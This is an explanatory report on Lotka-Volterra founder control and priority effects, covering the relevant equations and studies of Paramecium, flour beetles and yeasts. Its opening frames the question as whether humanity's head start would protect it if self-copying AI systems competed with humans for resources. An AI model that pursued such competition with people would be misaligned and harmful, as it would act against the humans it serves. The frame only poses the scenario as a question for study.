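# Founder control: when competition between species exceeds competition within them, and whether being first would protect humanity from AI

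## What does it mean for competition between species to exceed competition within them?

Founder control is one possible result of competition between two species, in which neither can invade territory that the other already fills. Whichever species starts with a large enough advantage in numbers drives the other out, so either can win. Ecologists derive this result from the two Lotka-Volterra equations. Loosely, it occurs when each species suffers more from competition with its rival than from competition among its own members.

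If AI systems came to compete with humans for land, energy and materials, humans would have been here first and would start out more numerous, but a program can copy itself far faster than people can raise children. If the contest worked like founder control, humanity's head start might protect it however fast AI systems copied themselves. When a head start decides a contest, and whether it would decide this one, depends largely on what exactly it means for competition between species to exceed competition within them. Defining that condition requires a little algebra.

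### One species on its own

A population with unlimited food and space grows in proportion to its own size. If N is the number of individuals, the population gains rN per unit of time, where r is the intrinsic growth rate: the growth per individual when a species is rare and has no competitor. No population keeps this up for long. The simplest correction is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

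Here dN/dt is the rate at which the population changes, and K is the carrying capacity, the population at which a species living alone stops growing. The term in brackets is the unfilled fraction of the carrying capacity. It is close to 1 when the species is rare and falls to 0 when N reaches K.

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause worked this out for *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled pond animal. He put five of them in half a cubic centimetre of nutrient medium, counted them daily for six days and fitted a logistic curve to the averages. He estimated a carrying capacity of 375 animals and an intrinsic growth rate of 2.309 per day, enough to multiply the population tenfold every day if nothing slowed it. On the first day, with about 20 animals in the tube, the population grew at 94.5% of its potential rate, adding about 45 animals a day. On the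 second day, with 137 animals, growth rose to 200 a day. By the fourth day there were 369 animals. At the intrinsic rate they would have been adding 852 a day, but with only 1.6% of the capacity left they were adding fewer than 14.

Gause described the unfilled fraction as "still vacant places", a handy picture that has misled people. The evolutionary biologist James Mallet, in *The struggle for existence*, a 2012 article that borrows Gause's title, objects that K is a balance between births and deaths and need not equal any count of places. He imagines a wood with a fixed number of nest boxes, one female to a box, where each newborn flies to a box at random and survives only if the box is empty. With 100 boxes, a birth rate of 0.5 per female per year and a death rate of 0.1, the population settles at 80, because deaths keep emptying boxes and newborns are slow to find them. If the birth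 rate doubles, it settles at 90. Faster breeding alone can therefore give a species a larger carrying capacity, which will matter when the newcomer is a fast breeder.

Mallet also concedes that real populations, except for some single-celled organisms, seldom follow the logistic curve closely. He defends it as a first approximation that works best near the carrying capacity. The curve's assumption that growth per individual is highest when the species is rarest is especially doubtful, because many animals do badly in very small groups, where they struggle to find mates or defend themselves.

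### Two species together

Adding a second species to the model requires a competition coefficient, which is the harm that one individual of the rival species does to a species' growth, divided by the harm done by one of the species' own members. Gause explained it as the number of the first species' places that one individual of the second takes up. The coefficient is 0 if the two species live on entirely different things, and close to 1 if they use the environment in the same way and to the same degree. It can be well above 1 if the rival eats a great deal or fouls the water with its waste.

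Suppose each rival in Gause's tube slows *Paramecium* growth as much as two *Paramecium* would, so the coefficient is 2. In a tube holding 100 *Paramecium* and 50 rivals, *Paramecium* then grows at the same rate per animal as in a tube holding 200 *Paramecium* alone. That rate is 1.08 a day, down from 1.69 without the rivals.

Call the species already established at its carrying capacity the resident, and the species arriving in its territory the newcomer. With the subscript 1 for the resident and 2 for the newcomer, the Lotka–Volterra competition equations are:

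dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

Each line is a logistic equation with one extra term. N₁ and N₂ are the two populations, r₁ and r₂ are their intrinsic growth rates, and K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities. The coefficient α₁₂ is the number of residents that would crowd the resident species as much as one newcomer does, and α₂₁ is the number of newcomers that would crowd the newcomer species as much as one resident does. Each individual counts as 1 toward crowding its own species.

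One calculation is enough to sort the outcomes. Put a handful of newcomers into a territory where the resident stands at K₁. The newcomers' own numbers are negligible, so the growth per newcomer is

r₂(1 − α₂₁K₁/K₂)

Write b for α₂₁K₁/K₂. If b is below 1 the newcomers increase, and if it is above 1 they dwindle. Now reverse the roles, with the newcomer species at its carrying capacity and a few residents trying to come back. Their growth per individual is r₁(1 − a), where a stands for α₁₂K₂/K₁. These are the scaled coefficients, the ones that appear when each population is measured as a fraction of its own carrying capacity. With x = N₁/K₁ and y = N₂/K₂ the equations shrink to

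dx/dt = r₁x(1 − x − ay)

dy/dt = r₂y(1 − y − bx)

so a is the newcomer's effect on the resident and b the resident's effect on the newcomer. There are four combinations, leaving out exact ties.

| Newcomer's effect on resident (a) | Resident's effect on newcomer (b) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | above 1 | The resident always wins |
| above 1 | below 1 | The newcomer always wins |
| below 1 | below 1 | Stable coexistence |
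| above 1 | above 1 | Founder control |

If both species have a carrying capacity of 1,000 and both competition coefficients are 0.5, each species can grow when it is rare, and the two settle at about 667 each, for a combined total above the 1,000 that either could reach alone. With the same carrying capacities, if residents harm newcomers at a coefficient of 2 and newcomers harm residents at 0.5, the resident wins whenever it is present at the start, even if it is rare.

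If both coefficients are 2, ten newcomers among 1,000 residents face crowding equal to 2,010 of their own kind in a place that supports 1,000, so their numbers collapse. The same happens to ten residents among 1,000 newcomers. The two species could coexist in exact balance in theory, but any small excess of one species grows until the other is gone.

Competition between species exceeds competition within them when a rare individual does worse in a territory full of the rival species than in one full of its own. An individual would just replace itself among a full population of its own species, but it leaves fewer descendants than that among a full population of the rival. Founder control requires this to hold for both species.

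The table omits the intrinsic growth rates because r₂ affects how fast the newcomers dwindle or increase, but b alone determines which they do. It also omits which species arrived first. Being first helps only because an early arrival has had time to become numerous, so a resident that has barely begun to fill its territory has little protection.

### When the carrying capacities differ

*An Explicitly Spatial Version of the Lotka–Volterra Model with Interspecific Competition* (Neuhauser and Pacala, 1999) gives the general condition for founder control as K₁ < α₁₂K₂ and K₂ < α₂₁K₁. Dividing the first inequality by K₁ and the second by K₂ gives a > 1 and b > 1, where a = α₁₂K₂/K₁ and b = α₂₁K₁/K₂. People often state the condition as "both competition coefficients exceed one", which is exact only when the two carrying capacities are equal.

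The difference can change the predicted outcome. Suppose the territory supports 1,000 residents but only 250 newcomers, and both unscaled coefficients are 2. Then 250 newcomers crowd the residents only as much as 500 residents would, so a is 0.5, and a few residents can always grow back among them. The resident wins from any start, although the shorthand would classify this as founder control. The shorthand can also miss founder control. Suppose the carrying capacities are the same, but each newcomer counts as five residents and each resident counts as half a newcomer. One unscaled coefficient is now only 0.5, yet a is 1.25 and b is 2, so the starting numbers decide the winner.

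Multiplying a by b cancels the carrying capacities and leaves α₁₂α₂₁, so founder control requires this product to exceed 1. When it does, founder control occurs if K₂/K₁ lies between 1/α₁₂ and α₂₁. With both coefficients at 2, for example, the newcomer's carrying capacity must be between half and twice the resident's. Above that range, the newcomer always wins, and the resident's head start only delays the outcome.

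### Where the model and the name come from

Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838, before ecology was a discipline, and Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered it independently in 1920. Pearl believed it was a law of nature and used it to predict that the population of the United States would level off at 197 million, but the population did not level off there. According to Mallet, the term "carrying capacity" came from range management, where it meant the amount of range needed to support a herd, and Eugene Odum's 1953 textbook was the first to apply it to K.

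Volterra extended the logistic idea to two species in 1926, and Lotka analysed the same case further in 1932. Volterra's version was narrower than the one above. As Gause reports it, each species' growth falls in proportion to the total food that both consume. If a resident eats h₁ and a newcomer h₂, then α₁₂ is h₂/h₁ and α₂₁ is h₁/h₂, and their product is exactly 1. So a and b cannot both exceed 1, and the same species always wins, except in a perfect tie. Founder control is possible only when the two coefficients can vary independently, as they do in Gause's equations. Two species that eat the same food, in Volterra's sense, therefore do not meet the condition unless each also harms the other in some way that harms its own kind less.

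Gause stressed exclusion, remarking that his equations permit no equilibrium between species in the same niche. He and the mathematician A. A. Witt then supplied the graphical analysis that students still learn, in *Behavior of Mixed Populations and the Problem of Natural Selection* (1935). For each species, they plotted the line of population sizes at which its growth is zero, then used the positions of the two lines to determine the outcome. Mallet points out that the paper's title refers to natural selection because biologists before the Second World War treated ecological competition and natural selection as the same subject.

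The term "founder control" came later. It goes back at least to Peter Yodzis's *Competition for Space and the Structure of Ecological Communities* (1978), a book mainly about plants and about animals that live fixed in one spot. One chapter is called "Founder Controlled Communities" and the next "Dominance Controlled Communities". In a dominance-controlled community, one species of each pair displaces the other regardless of which was there first. Later writers tend to cite Yodzis's 1989 textbook instead. Schreiber (1998), in *On the stabilizing effect of specialist predators on founder-controlled communities*, cites the textbook and defines the idea for any number of species: a community is founder-controlled if, with any one species alone at its carrying capacity, a small population of any other species shrinks. This definition applies to any model in which species crowd one another, not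 only the Lotka–Volterra equations above, so it is useful if one doubts their straight-line assumptions.

Ecologists also speak of "priority effects", a term that Wittmann and Fukami (2018) credit to a 1974 paper by Montgomery Slatkin. In the loose sense, a priority effect is any case in which the order of arrival changes how species affect one another. The effect can fade over time, and it can help as well as harm. For example, desert shrubs that arrive first can shade the ground and so let less hardy plants grow. In the strict sense, there is a priority effect only if different orders of arrival lead to different stable end states. For two competitors in the Lotka–Volterra model, a priority effect in this strict sense is the same thing as founder control.

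In their 2024 review *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology*, Stroud, Delory and colleagues think the strict sense of "priority effect" has little practical use. Fires, storms and other disturbances keep setting communities back before they reach a stable state, and an effect that would eventually vanish can have lasting consequences in the meantime. That seems right for managing a prairie. Whether a head start would protect humanity is a different question, because a resident whose advantage only delays the newcomer's victory still goes extinct. This report therefore uses "priority effect" in its strict sense, although a delay of some centuries would still matter to the people living through it.

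## Why are there two stable outcomes, and which starting numbers lead to each?

When b exceeds 1, a few newcomers dwindle in a territory full of residents, but a large enough group could still take it over. The size needed depends on a balance point where competition keeps both populations constant. The starting numbers that lead to that point form a line. The resident species wins from starting numbers on one side of the line, and the newcomer wins from those on the other.

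To find the line, let u be the resident's population as a fraction of its carrying capacity and v the newcomer's (the x and y used above). Measure time in units of 1/r₁. The resident's intrinsic growth rate is then 1, the newcomer's is the growth ratio s = r₂/r₁, and the equations become

u′ = u(1 − u − av)

v′ = sv(1 − v − bu)

where the prime means "rate of change of". One unit of time is how long a rare resident species with no competitor takes to multiply about 2.7 times. For a species that can grow by 2% a year, that is 50 years.

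The example throughout uses a = 2, b = 1.5 and s = 1, so newcomers harm residents somewhat more than residents harm newcomers, and the two species breed equally fast.

### Why a full territory repels a few arrivals

In these units, a few newcomers in a territory full of the other species have a growth rate of s(1 − b), and a few residents in the same position have a growth rate of 1 − a. In the example these rates are −0.5 and −1, so the newcomers would lose about 39% of their number in each unit of time, and the residents about 63%.

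"Residents only" and "newcomers only" are both stable outcomes, meaning that any small disturbance dies away. For example, if a bad season pushes the established species slightly below capacity, it grows back. An empty territory is not stable, because either species can grow there.

This test applies beyond the Lotka–Volterra equations. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024) point out in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* that the sign of a rare arrival's growth rate does not depend on how well those equations describe the rest of the dynamics. They also note the test's main weakness, that a species may fail to invade at low density but succeed at high density.

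### The balance point

Two stable outcomes need something between them. Residents neither grow nor shrink when u + av = 1, and newcomers neither grow nor shrink when v + bu = 1. Substituting v = 1 − bu into the first equation gives u(1 − ab) = 1 − a, and so

u\* = (a − 1)/(ab − 1)

v\* = (b − 1)/(ab − 1)

In the example, ab − 1 is 2, so the balance point is at u = 0.5 and v = 0.25. Crowding there is 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1 for residents and 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1 for newcomers, so neither population grows or shrinks.

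Oddly, the balance point has more residents when newcomers are more harmful to them. Raising a from 2 to 3 moves it to about u = 0.57 and v = 0.14, because fewer newcomers are now enough to keep the number of residents steady.

To see whether the populations would stay at this point, suppose that they are slightly off it, with u = u\* + p and v = v\* + q. Ignoring products of small quantities, the equations become

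p′ = −u\*(p + aq)

q′ = −sv\*(bp + q)

Any small deviation is a sum of two parts. In each part the ratio of p to q stays fixed while the size grows or shrinks exponentially, and the two rates (the eigenvalues) multiply to give the determinant of the four coefficients:

su\*v\*(1 − ab)

Under founder control, ab exceeds 1, so the determinant is negative. One rate must therefore be positive and the other negative. Such a point is called a saddle, because a ball on a saddle rolls back towards the middle from the front or rear but falls off either side.

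With the example's numbers, p′ = −0.5p − q and q′ = −0.375p − 0.25q. The determinant is 0.125 − 0.375 = −0.25, and the two rates are −1 and 0.25. The part that shrinks, at rate −1, is a shared excess or shortage, with both species above the balance or both below it by the same proportion. The part that grows, at rate 0.25, has one species above its balance and the other below. Overcrowding therefore fades quickly, while a lead doubles in about 2.8 units of time.

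If a and b are both below 1, the determinant is positive and both rates are negative, so the same formulas describe stable coexistence. If only one of them exceeds 1, either u\* or v\* is negative, so there is no balance with both species present. Founder control is therefore the only case in which such a balance exists but is unstable. *Disentangling the effects of external perturbations on coexistence and priority effects* (Song, Rohr and colleagues, 2020) states this equivalence.

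### Why a small lead feeds on itself

Suppose the two species are exactly in balance and a few extra residents appear. Each extra resident crowds its own species by one unit and the newcomers by 1.5, so both species shrink a little, but the newcomers shrink faster. Each newcomer lost relieves the remaining newcomers of one unit of crowding and the residents of two, so the residents start growing again, which crowds the newcomers further.

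If individuals crowded their own species more than the other, a few extra residents would mainly hold back their own species, and its lead would fade. Under founder control, a species instead grows better the larger its share of the combined population, which ecologists call positive frequency dependence. In *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects*, Zou and Rudolf separate priority effects of this kind from those in which arrival time changes the competitors' traits. The Lotka–Volterra equations have no term for arrival time, so they can produce only the frequency-dependent kind.

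### How many newcomers are enough?

With equal growth rates, the exact answer takes one line of algebra. Subtract the resident's growth per individual from the newcomer's:

(1 − v − bu) − (1 − u − av) = (a − 1)v − (b − 1)u

This difference is the rate of change of the logarithm of v/u. If (a − 1)v is larger than (b − 1)u, the newcomers' share of the total population rises, which makes the inequality stronger. If it is smaller, their share keeps falling. If the two are equal, the ratio v/u never changes, and the populations move along a straight line to the saddle.

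That line is the separatrix, the boundary between the starting points from which one species wins and those from which the other wins. It runs from the origin through the saddle. *Nucleation beyond Equilibrium* (Lequin, Biroli and Scalliet, 2026) gives the resulting rule that the resident wins if (b − 1)u exceeds (a − 1)v at the start.

In the example, the newcomer wins if v is more than half of u. Against a resident population at its carrying capacity, the newcomer therefore has to start at more than half of its own carrying capacity. If the territory can support 1,000 residents or 10,000 newcomers, more than 5,000 newcomers have to arrive, which is more than five for every resident.

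When newcomers invade at 60% of capacity, the territory is so crowded that both groups decline, residents at an initial rate of 1.2 per individual and newcomers at 1.1. That small difference decides the outcome. After about 2.3 units of time, the newcomers reach their low point of about 33% of capacity and begin to recover, while the residents, at about 45%, keep declining. Had the newcomers arrived at 40%, the initial rates of decline would have been 0.8 for residents and 0.9 for newcomers, and the residents would have recovered instead. An early decline in both groups is therefore poor evidence of which will win.

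Only the ratio of the two starting populations matters here, so a resident species at 10% of its carrying capacity loses to newcomers at 6% of theirs. The more numerous species doesn't always win. The resident has filled more of its capacity, but it loses because each newcomer does more damage than each resident.

The threshold against a full resident is (b − 1)/(a − 1), which varies widely within founder control. The table keeps a at 2 and changes only b, the harm residents do to newcomers.

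| Resident's effect on newcomer (b) | Newcomers needed against a full resident, as a share of their own capacity | Share of all starting points that the resident wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 200% | 75% |

At b = 1.01 the resident meets the condition for founder control, but newcomers at 2% of capacity would still displace it. At b = 3 the newcomers would need twice as many individuals as the territory could support. The resident's protection therefore depends on how far b is above 1 compared with how far a is, and showing that a contest has the form of founder control is not enough to show that the resident is safe.

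*Resilience Analysis for Competing Populations* (Fassoni and Braga, 2019) names the measures in the last two columns. The resident's "precariousness" is the smallest number of newcomers that can displace it. The name is confusing because a resident with higher precariousness is harder to displace. "Latitude" is the share of starting points from which the resident wins, with each species starting anywhere between zero and capacity. Latitude would be the right measure if starting numbers were random, but precariousness is the relevant one for a species that already fills its territory.

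Fassoni and Braga's main contribution is to prove that this picture holds for any growth ratio. The two populations could conceivably cycle forever, as predators and prey do in some models. To rule this out, they divide both rates of change by uv, which changes the speed along each path but not the path itself. Under the altered flow, any patch of starting points shrinks in area as it moves. The region inside a closed loop would keep the same area, so no loop can exist. They also show that neither population can stay above its carrying capacity. Every path must therefore settle at one of the four resting points, and every start with both species present, except those exactly on the separatrix, ends with only one species left.

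The separatrix, the boundary between the starting numbers that lead to each outcome, always runs from the origin through the saddle. It is straight only when the two species have the same growth rate. If the rates differ, it curves, which changes how many newcomers are needed to displace a resident species at its carrying capacity.

### Why close contests take so long

A contest that starts near the separatrix takes a long time to finish. The populations first move towards the saddle, where neither species grows or shrinks, and then move away only as quickly as one species' small lead grows.

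In the example, the lead grows at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time near the saddle, so starting ten times closer to the separatrix makes the contest about nine units longer. Newcomers that arrive at 60% of capacity reduce the residents to below 1% of their own capacity in about 13 units. Newcomers that arrive at 51% take about 22 units, and at 50.1% about 31. If both species can grow by 2% a year when rare, these times are roughly 650, 1,100 and 1,550 years. For much of that time, the two species would appear to coexist in nearly constant numbers.

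Chatterjee and Acharyya (2022), in *Critical Slowing Down along the Separatrix of Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition*, found the same pattern in simulations of rabbits and sheep competing for grass. They fixed the starting number of sheep, moved the starting number of rabbits towards the separatrix in small steps, and timed how long the populations took to settle. This time grew logarithmically as the starting point neared the separatrix, and in each run the populations paused at the saddle before settling.

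They saw no clear slowdown when they started below the saddle, with both species scarce, and attributed this to the limited space between the separatrix and the axes. That explanation seems wrong, because in the equations any trajectory that starts close enough to the lower half of the separatrix also passes close to the saddle and is delayed in the same way. More likely, their starting points were not close enough to the separatrix to show the delay.

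Ecologists call such a delay a "crawl-by", which *Transient inconsistency between population density and fisheries yields without bycatch species extinction* defines as a long stay near an unstable, saddle-type equilibrium. Crawl-bys make founder control hard to recognise in the field, because two species can appear to coexist for a few decades before one goes extinct. The delay also depends on how strongly the species compete. If a and b are both 1.1, a lead near the saddle takes almost 15 time units to double, compared with 2.8 in the example. If both are 1, the lead does not grow, because the two species are interchangeable and any mixture that fills the territory stays as it is.

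### The same condition in modern coexistence theory

Many recent studies use modern coexistence theory, developed largely by the ecologist Peter Chesson, instead of a and b. It sorts the differences between two competitors into two kinds. Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, describe fitness differences as those that make one species the better competitor overall. Differences of the other kind are stabilising if each species suffers more from its own members than from the other species, and destabilising if each suffers more from the other species. Founder control occurs when destabilising differences are large compared with fitness differences.

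Song and colleagues give the exact inequality. In the scaled coefficients it is

1/√(ab) < √(a/b) < √(ab)

The middle term is the fitness ratio, which is above 1 when the newcomer is the stronger competitor and below 1 when the resident is. The term on the right is the "niche overlap", which must exceed 1 for the inequality to hold. The name fits ordinary coexistence better, since an overlap greater than complete is a strange idea. The left-hand inequality reduces to a > 1 and the right-hand one to b > 1, so together they restate the earlier condition.

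The new form shows that a resident can hold out against a better competitor, but only up to a limit, and that its margin shrinks well before that limit. In the example, the niche overlap is √3, or 1.73, and the fitness ratio is 1.15 in the newcomer's favor. Founder control still protects the resident because 1.15 is less than 1.73. If the overlap stays the same but the newcomer improves, so that a = 2.5 and b = 1.2, the fitness ratio rises to 1.44 and newcomers need only 13% of their capacity to win. When the ratio reaches 1.73, the threshold is zero and the newcomer wins from any start.

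Grainger and colleagues measured destabilising differences and fitness differences in four strains of yeast that live in flower nectar. They grew each strain alone, and also introduced it into established populations of the others, in artificial nectars with two levels of sugar and three of acidity. More than 90% of the pairings had destabilising differences, but only 13 of the 32 combinations of pair and nectar that they analysed showed founder control. In the other 19, only one of the two strains could invade the other. Fitness differences were often too large for destabilising differences to decide the outcome. The effect of sugar supported this explanation, since high-sugar nectar narrowed the fitness differences, left the destabilising differences about the same, and made founder control more likely. The counts are less certain, because in seven of the 13 cases the margin of error left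 open the possibility that one strain could invade and exclude the other.

Grainger and colleagues count differences in growth rate among the fitness differences, although r₁ and r₂ do not appear in a or b. Song and colleagues trace apparent contradictions like this to two ways of writing the equations. In one, each competitor reduces a species' growth rate by a fixed amount, so a species with a higher intrinsic growth rate also has a higher carrying capacity, which changes a and b. In the other, which this report uses, the carrying capacities are set separately, so changing only the growth rates does not change a or b.

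### When a third outcome appears

The proof that one species must disappear assumes that all members of a species are alike, but flour beetles differ by life stage. Adults and larvae eat eggs, and adults also eat pupae, both of their own species and of others.

The ecologist Thomas Park studied competition between two of these species, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*, for about 20 years. In the final experiment, which he published with P. H. Leslie and D. B. Mertz in 1968, one species died out in 24 of 25 mixed cultures. In the remaining culture, which began with four adults of *castaneum* and 32 of *confusum*, both were still alive when the experiment ended after 960 days, or more than 30 generations. Leslie, Park and Mertz had fitted a model with the same possible outcomes as the Lotka–Volterra equations. It predicted founder control but could not explain the culture in which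 both species survived.

Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues (2003) offered an explanation in *Park's Tribolium competition experiments*, using a model that tracks the larvae, pupae and adults of each species separately, with 12 coefficients for who eats whom. They gradually doubled the rate at which each species' larvae eat the other's eggs. At the low end, the two species coexisted. As the rate rose, *castaneum* won whatever the starting numbers. After a narrow transitional range, ordinary founder control appeared, with two stable outcomes and a saddle between them.

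Raising the rate still further made coexistence possible again. The two single-species outcomes remained stable, but there was now a third stable outcome, in which both species persist and their numbers alternate between two levels. The species settled into this cycle if they started with roughly equal numbers, but a large initial advantage for either still led to the other's extinction. The cycle persisted however high Edmunds and colleagues set the rate.

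More intense competition can have this effect because it synchronises the two species' life cycles. Both then have their eggs and pupae at about the same time, when fewer larvae and adults are around to eat them, so each cannibal meets fewer victims even though it is more destructive.

This explanation of Park's beetles is a conjecture. Edmunds and colleagues chose biologically reasonable coefficients without fitting them to the 1968 counts, which covered only adults. They also have to assume that the surviving culture's coefficients drifted from the range that gives founder control into the range that gives the cycle. The original experimenters reported that the *confusum* strain had become more harmful to its rival by day 60, which makes such a drift plausible. But the model also produces long periods of temporary coexistence when the coefficients are just short of the range that gives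 the cycle, so 960 days of coexistence in one culture cannot show that the two species would have lasted.

The model is more persuasive as a counterexample to the general rule that strong competition between species forces one of them out. When the members of each species differ by age, both species can sometimes persist. A full population of either species is still stable, so the resident can still repel a handful of arrivals. But if a newcomer arrives in large numbers, so that the starting mix is in the middle of the range, it might neither win nor disappear, and the resident would have to share the territory indefinitely.

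## Does faster reproduction help a newcomer against an established species?

The growth ratio s appears in neither a nor b, so it does not affect whether a few newcomers increase or dwindle. By itself, this implies that a species could breed a thousand times as fast as the resident and still fail to invade. But faster breeding often comes with other changes, such as a larger carrying capacity or quicker recovery from losses that strike both species. In those cases faster breeding can end founder control, sometimes with only a modest increase in speed.

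### If only the growth rate changes

Suppose the newcomer's intrinsic growth rate rises while both carrying capacities and both competition coefficients stay the same. This raises s in the equation v′ = sv(1 − v − bu). Because s multiplies everything else on the right-hand side, the newcomer population grows or shrinks faster at any given level of crowding, but a higher s doesn't change whether it grows or shrinks.

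A few newcomers in a full territory die out. In the example, with a = 2 and b = 1.5, they take about 9 units of time to fall to 1% of their starting number if they breed as fast as the residents, and less than one unit if they breed ten times as fast. If the residents can grow by 2% a year, those times are about 460 years and 46 years.

Speed also hurts a large group of newcomers. Solving the equations numerically gives the number needed to displace a resident at its carrying capacity:

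| Newcomer's growth rate relative to the resident's (s) | Newcomers needed, as a share of their own capacity |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 240% |
| 10 | 1,250% |

If the newcomers reproduced more than about 2.5 times as fast as the established species, they would have to arrive in larger numbers than the territory could support in order to displace it. If they reproduced infinitely fast, no number of arrivals would be enough.

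This happens because a large arrival overcrowds the territory, so both species decline at first. Newcomers that breed faster also die back faster here, which gives them less time to reduce the residents' numbers. Newcomers arriving at 60% of capacity win if the two species breed equally fast, as the previous section described, but lose if they breed twice as fast as the residents. Doubling their speed raises their initial rate of decline from 1.1 to 2.2, while the residents' rate stays at 1.2.

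Fassoni and Braga prove that, in general, the saddle does not depend on s and the separatrix pivots on it. As the newcomer gets faster, the separatrix rises where residents are numerous, so more newcomers are needed to displace them, and falls where residents are scarce, so fewer are needed. (One line of their theorem swaps the two directions, but their abstract, formula and limiting cases all agree with this version.) Bian (2025), in *Adaptive dynamics of nonlocal competition models with heterogeneous resources*, describes a separatrix that always slopes upward. As resident numbers increase, it gets steeper if the newcomer is faster and flattens out if the resident is.

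Fassoni and Braga also approximate the separatrix with a simple formula, v = v\*(u/u\*)ˢ. It is exact when both species reproduce at the same speed and close when the newcomer is slower. At half the resident's speed, it gives a threshold of 35% of capacity, and the true threshold is 37%. It is inaccurate for fast newcomers, and at ten times the resident's speed it gives 256 times capacity instead of 12.5 times.

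Faster reproduction is an advantage in a nearly empty territory, where both species have room to grow. Suppose the residents are at 1% of their carrying capacity. Newcomers that breed equally fast must start at more than 0.5% of theirs to win, but newcomers that breed twice as fast need only about 0.014%. If the two carrying capacities are equal, the faster newcomers could win while outnumbered about 70 to 1.

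As the newcomer's speed increases without limit, the separatrix approaches a vertical line through the saddle, at u = 0.5 in the example. The newcomers adjust to the number of residents almost at once, so the outcome depends only on whether the residents start above or below half of their capacity. If the residents start between half and two-thirds of capacity, the newcomers increase at first, but the residents then recover and eliminate them. If the residents start below half, even a tiny group of newcomers takes over.

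A resident species that has filled its territory therefore gains from the newcomer's speed, provided that speed really is the only thing that changes.

### If each resident does a fixed amount of harm

As noted above, the competition equations also have an older form, in which each individual subtracts a fixed amount from a species' growth rate. For the newcomer it is

dN₂/dt = N₂(r₂ − c₂₂N₂ − c₂₁N₁)

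Here c₂₂ is the amount by which each newcomer lowers the growth rate of the newcomer species, and c₂₁ is the amount by which each resident lowers it. A newcomer species living alone stops growing when c₂₂N₂ equals r₂, so its carrying capacity K₂ is r₂/c₂₂. If r₂ doubles and c₂₂ stays the same, K₂ doubles.

Substituting this into the definition of b gives b = c₂₁K₁/r₂, which is the amount by which a full population of residents lowers the newcomers' growth rate, divided by the growth rate the newcomers would have without residents. Suppose newcomers alone would grow by 2% a year, and a full population of residents lowers this by 3 percentage points. Then b is 1.5 and the newcomers shrink by 1% a year. If the newcomers' growth rate without residents doubles to 4% and the residents still lower it by 3 points, the newcomers grow by 1% a year and can invade.

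In the earlier form, with the carrying capacity fixed, doubling the newcomers' growth rate would also have doubled the harm the residents do to them. The residents would have taken 6 percentage points off the newcomers' growth, and the newcomers would have shrunk by 2% a year. The dispute over whether speed helps is about whether this harm rises with the growth rate.

If the harm per individual stays fixed, multiplying the newcomer's growth rate by some factor multiplies a by that factor and divides b by it. In the example, a factor above 1.5 brings b below 1 and a above 3, so the newcomer wins whatever the starting populations.

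Smaller increases in breeding speed also change how many newcomers are needed. Suppose the territory can at first support 1,000 newcomers, and 500 are enough to displace a full resident population when the two species breed equally fast. If the newcomers breed 20% faster and their carrying capacity stays at 1,000, the number needed rises to about 554. If the harm per individual stays the same instead, the number falls to about 227.

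Founder control in this form requires the two growth rates to be fairly similar. Bian gives the exact range for the case where both species crowd their own members equally. With the example's coefficients, founder control occurs only if the newcomer's growth rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the resident's. Below that range the resident always wins, and above it the newcomer does. These limits match those in the first section for the ratio of the carrying capacities, because the two ratios are equal here.

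The fixed-harm form underlies a common statement in recent ecology, that similar growth rates promote founder control and unequal ones promote a fixed winner. In *Understanding the emergence of contingent and deterministic exclusion in multispecies communities*, Song, Uricchio and colleagues (2021) hold the strengths of competition constant and ask which growth rates are compatible with each outcome. They studied three introduced annual grasses and two native perennial grasses in a Californian reserve, using birth, survival and competition rates from an earlier field experiment there. They simulated every order of arrival rather than observing which grasses died out in the field. They concluded that living for several years raises the perennials' effective growth rates, which makes the order of arrival more likely to decide which species survive. Here faster growth creates founder control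 because a species that would otherwise always lose can keep territory it reaches first.

If every individual crowds its own species and the other equally, the species that grows faster wins. *Microbial diversity and ecological complexity emerging from environmental variation* (Babajanyan, Garushyants and colleagues, 2024) models two strains of microbe with growth rates of 1.8 and 1, where each individual of either strain lowers both rates by 0.1. Alone, the fast strain reaches a population of 18 and the slow one 10. Together in a constant environment, the fast strain always eliminates the slow one, however rare the fast strain is at the start. There is no founder control because the product of a and b is exactly 1.

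A head start can also help by giving the resident time to adapt to its territory. In *Character displacement or priority effects*, Morita and Yamamichi (2024) simulate a resident that evolves and a newcomer that does not. The newcomers arrive with a tenth of the resident's starting population. If they arrive after 25 generations, the resident is still poorly adapted and evolves away from the newcomer's way of life, so both survive. If they arrive after 50, the resident has adapted to local conditions and the newcomers die out. Raising the newcomer's fecundity, which also raises the carrying capacity in this model, lets it establish itself at later dates, so faster reproduction can partly make up for arriving late.

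### Which form should one believe?

The two forms are the same equation in different variables, so they make identical predictions for any one set of numbers. They differ only in what a person naturally holds constant when imagining a larger r.

Kuno (1991), in *Some strange properties of the logistic equation defined with r and K*, called it a "familiar but incredible conclusion" that reproductive potential has no effect on the outcome of competition. He blamed the unstated assumption that the carrying capacity, K, can stay constant while the intrinsic growth rate, r, changes. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith had also noticed the problem, but he blamed the logistic equation itself and built a different model.

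Mallet thinks ecologists inherited the problem by accident. Verhulst, Lotka and Volterra all wrote the fixed-harm form. Pearl preferred the version with K, the level at which a population stops growing, because he fitted curves by estimating K first and then working out the growth rate. Gause learned this method in Moscow from W. W. Alpatov, who had worked with Pearl in the United States. After the war, textbooks copied Gause. In *Why not teach ecology using the simpler Verhulst form*, a page for teachers, Mallet writes that growth rates are "very much involved in competition stability, as they should be!"

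Treating r and K as independent can produce nonsense. If r is negative and the population is above K, the equation multiplies two negative numbers, so the population grows to infinity in a finite time. In 1925 the statistician Edwin Bidwell Wilson mocked Pearl by fitting Pearl's equation to Canadian data, which gave Canada an infinite population by 2012.

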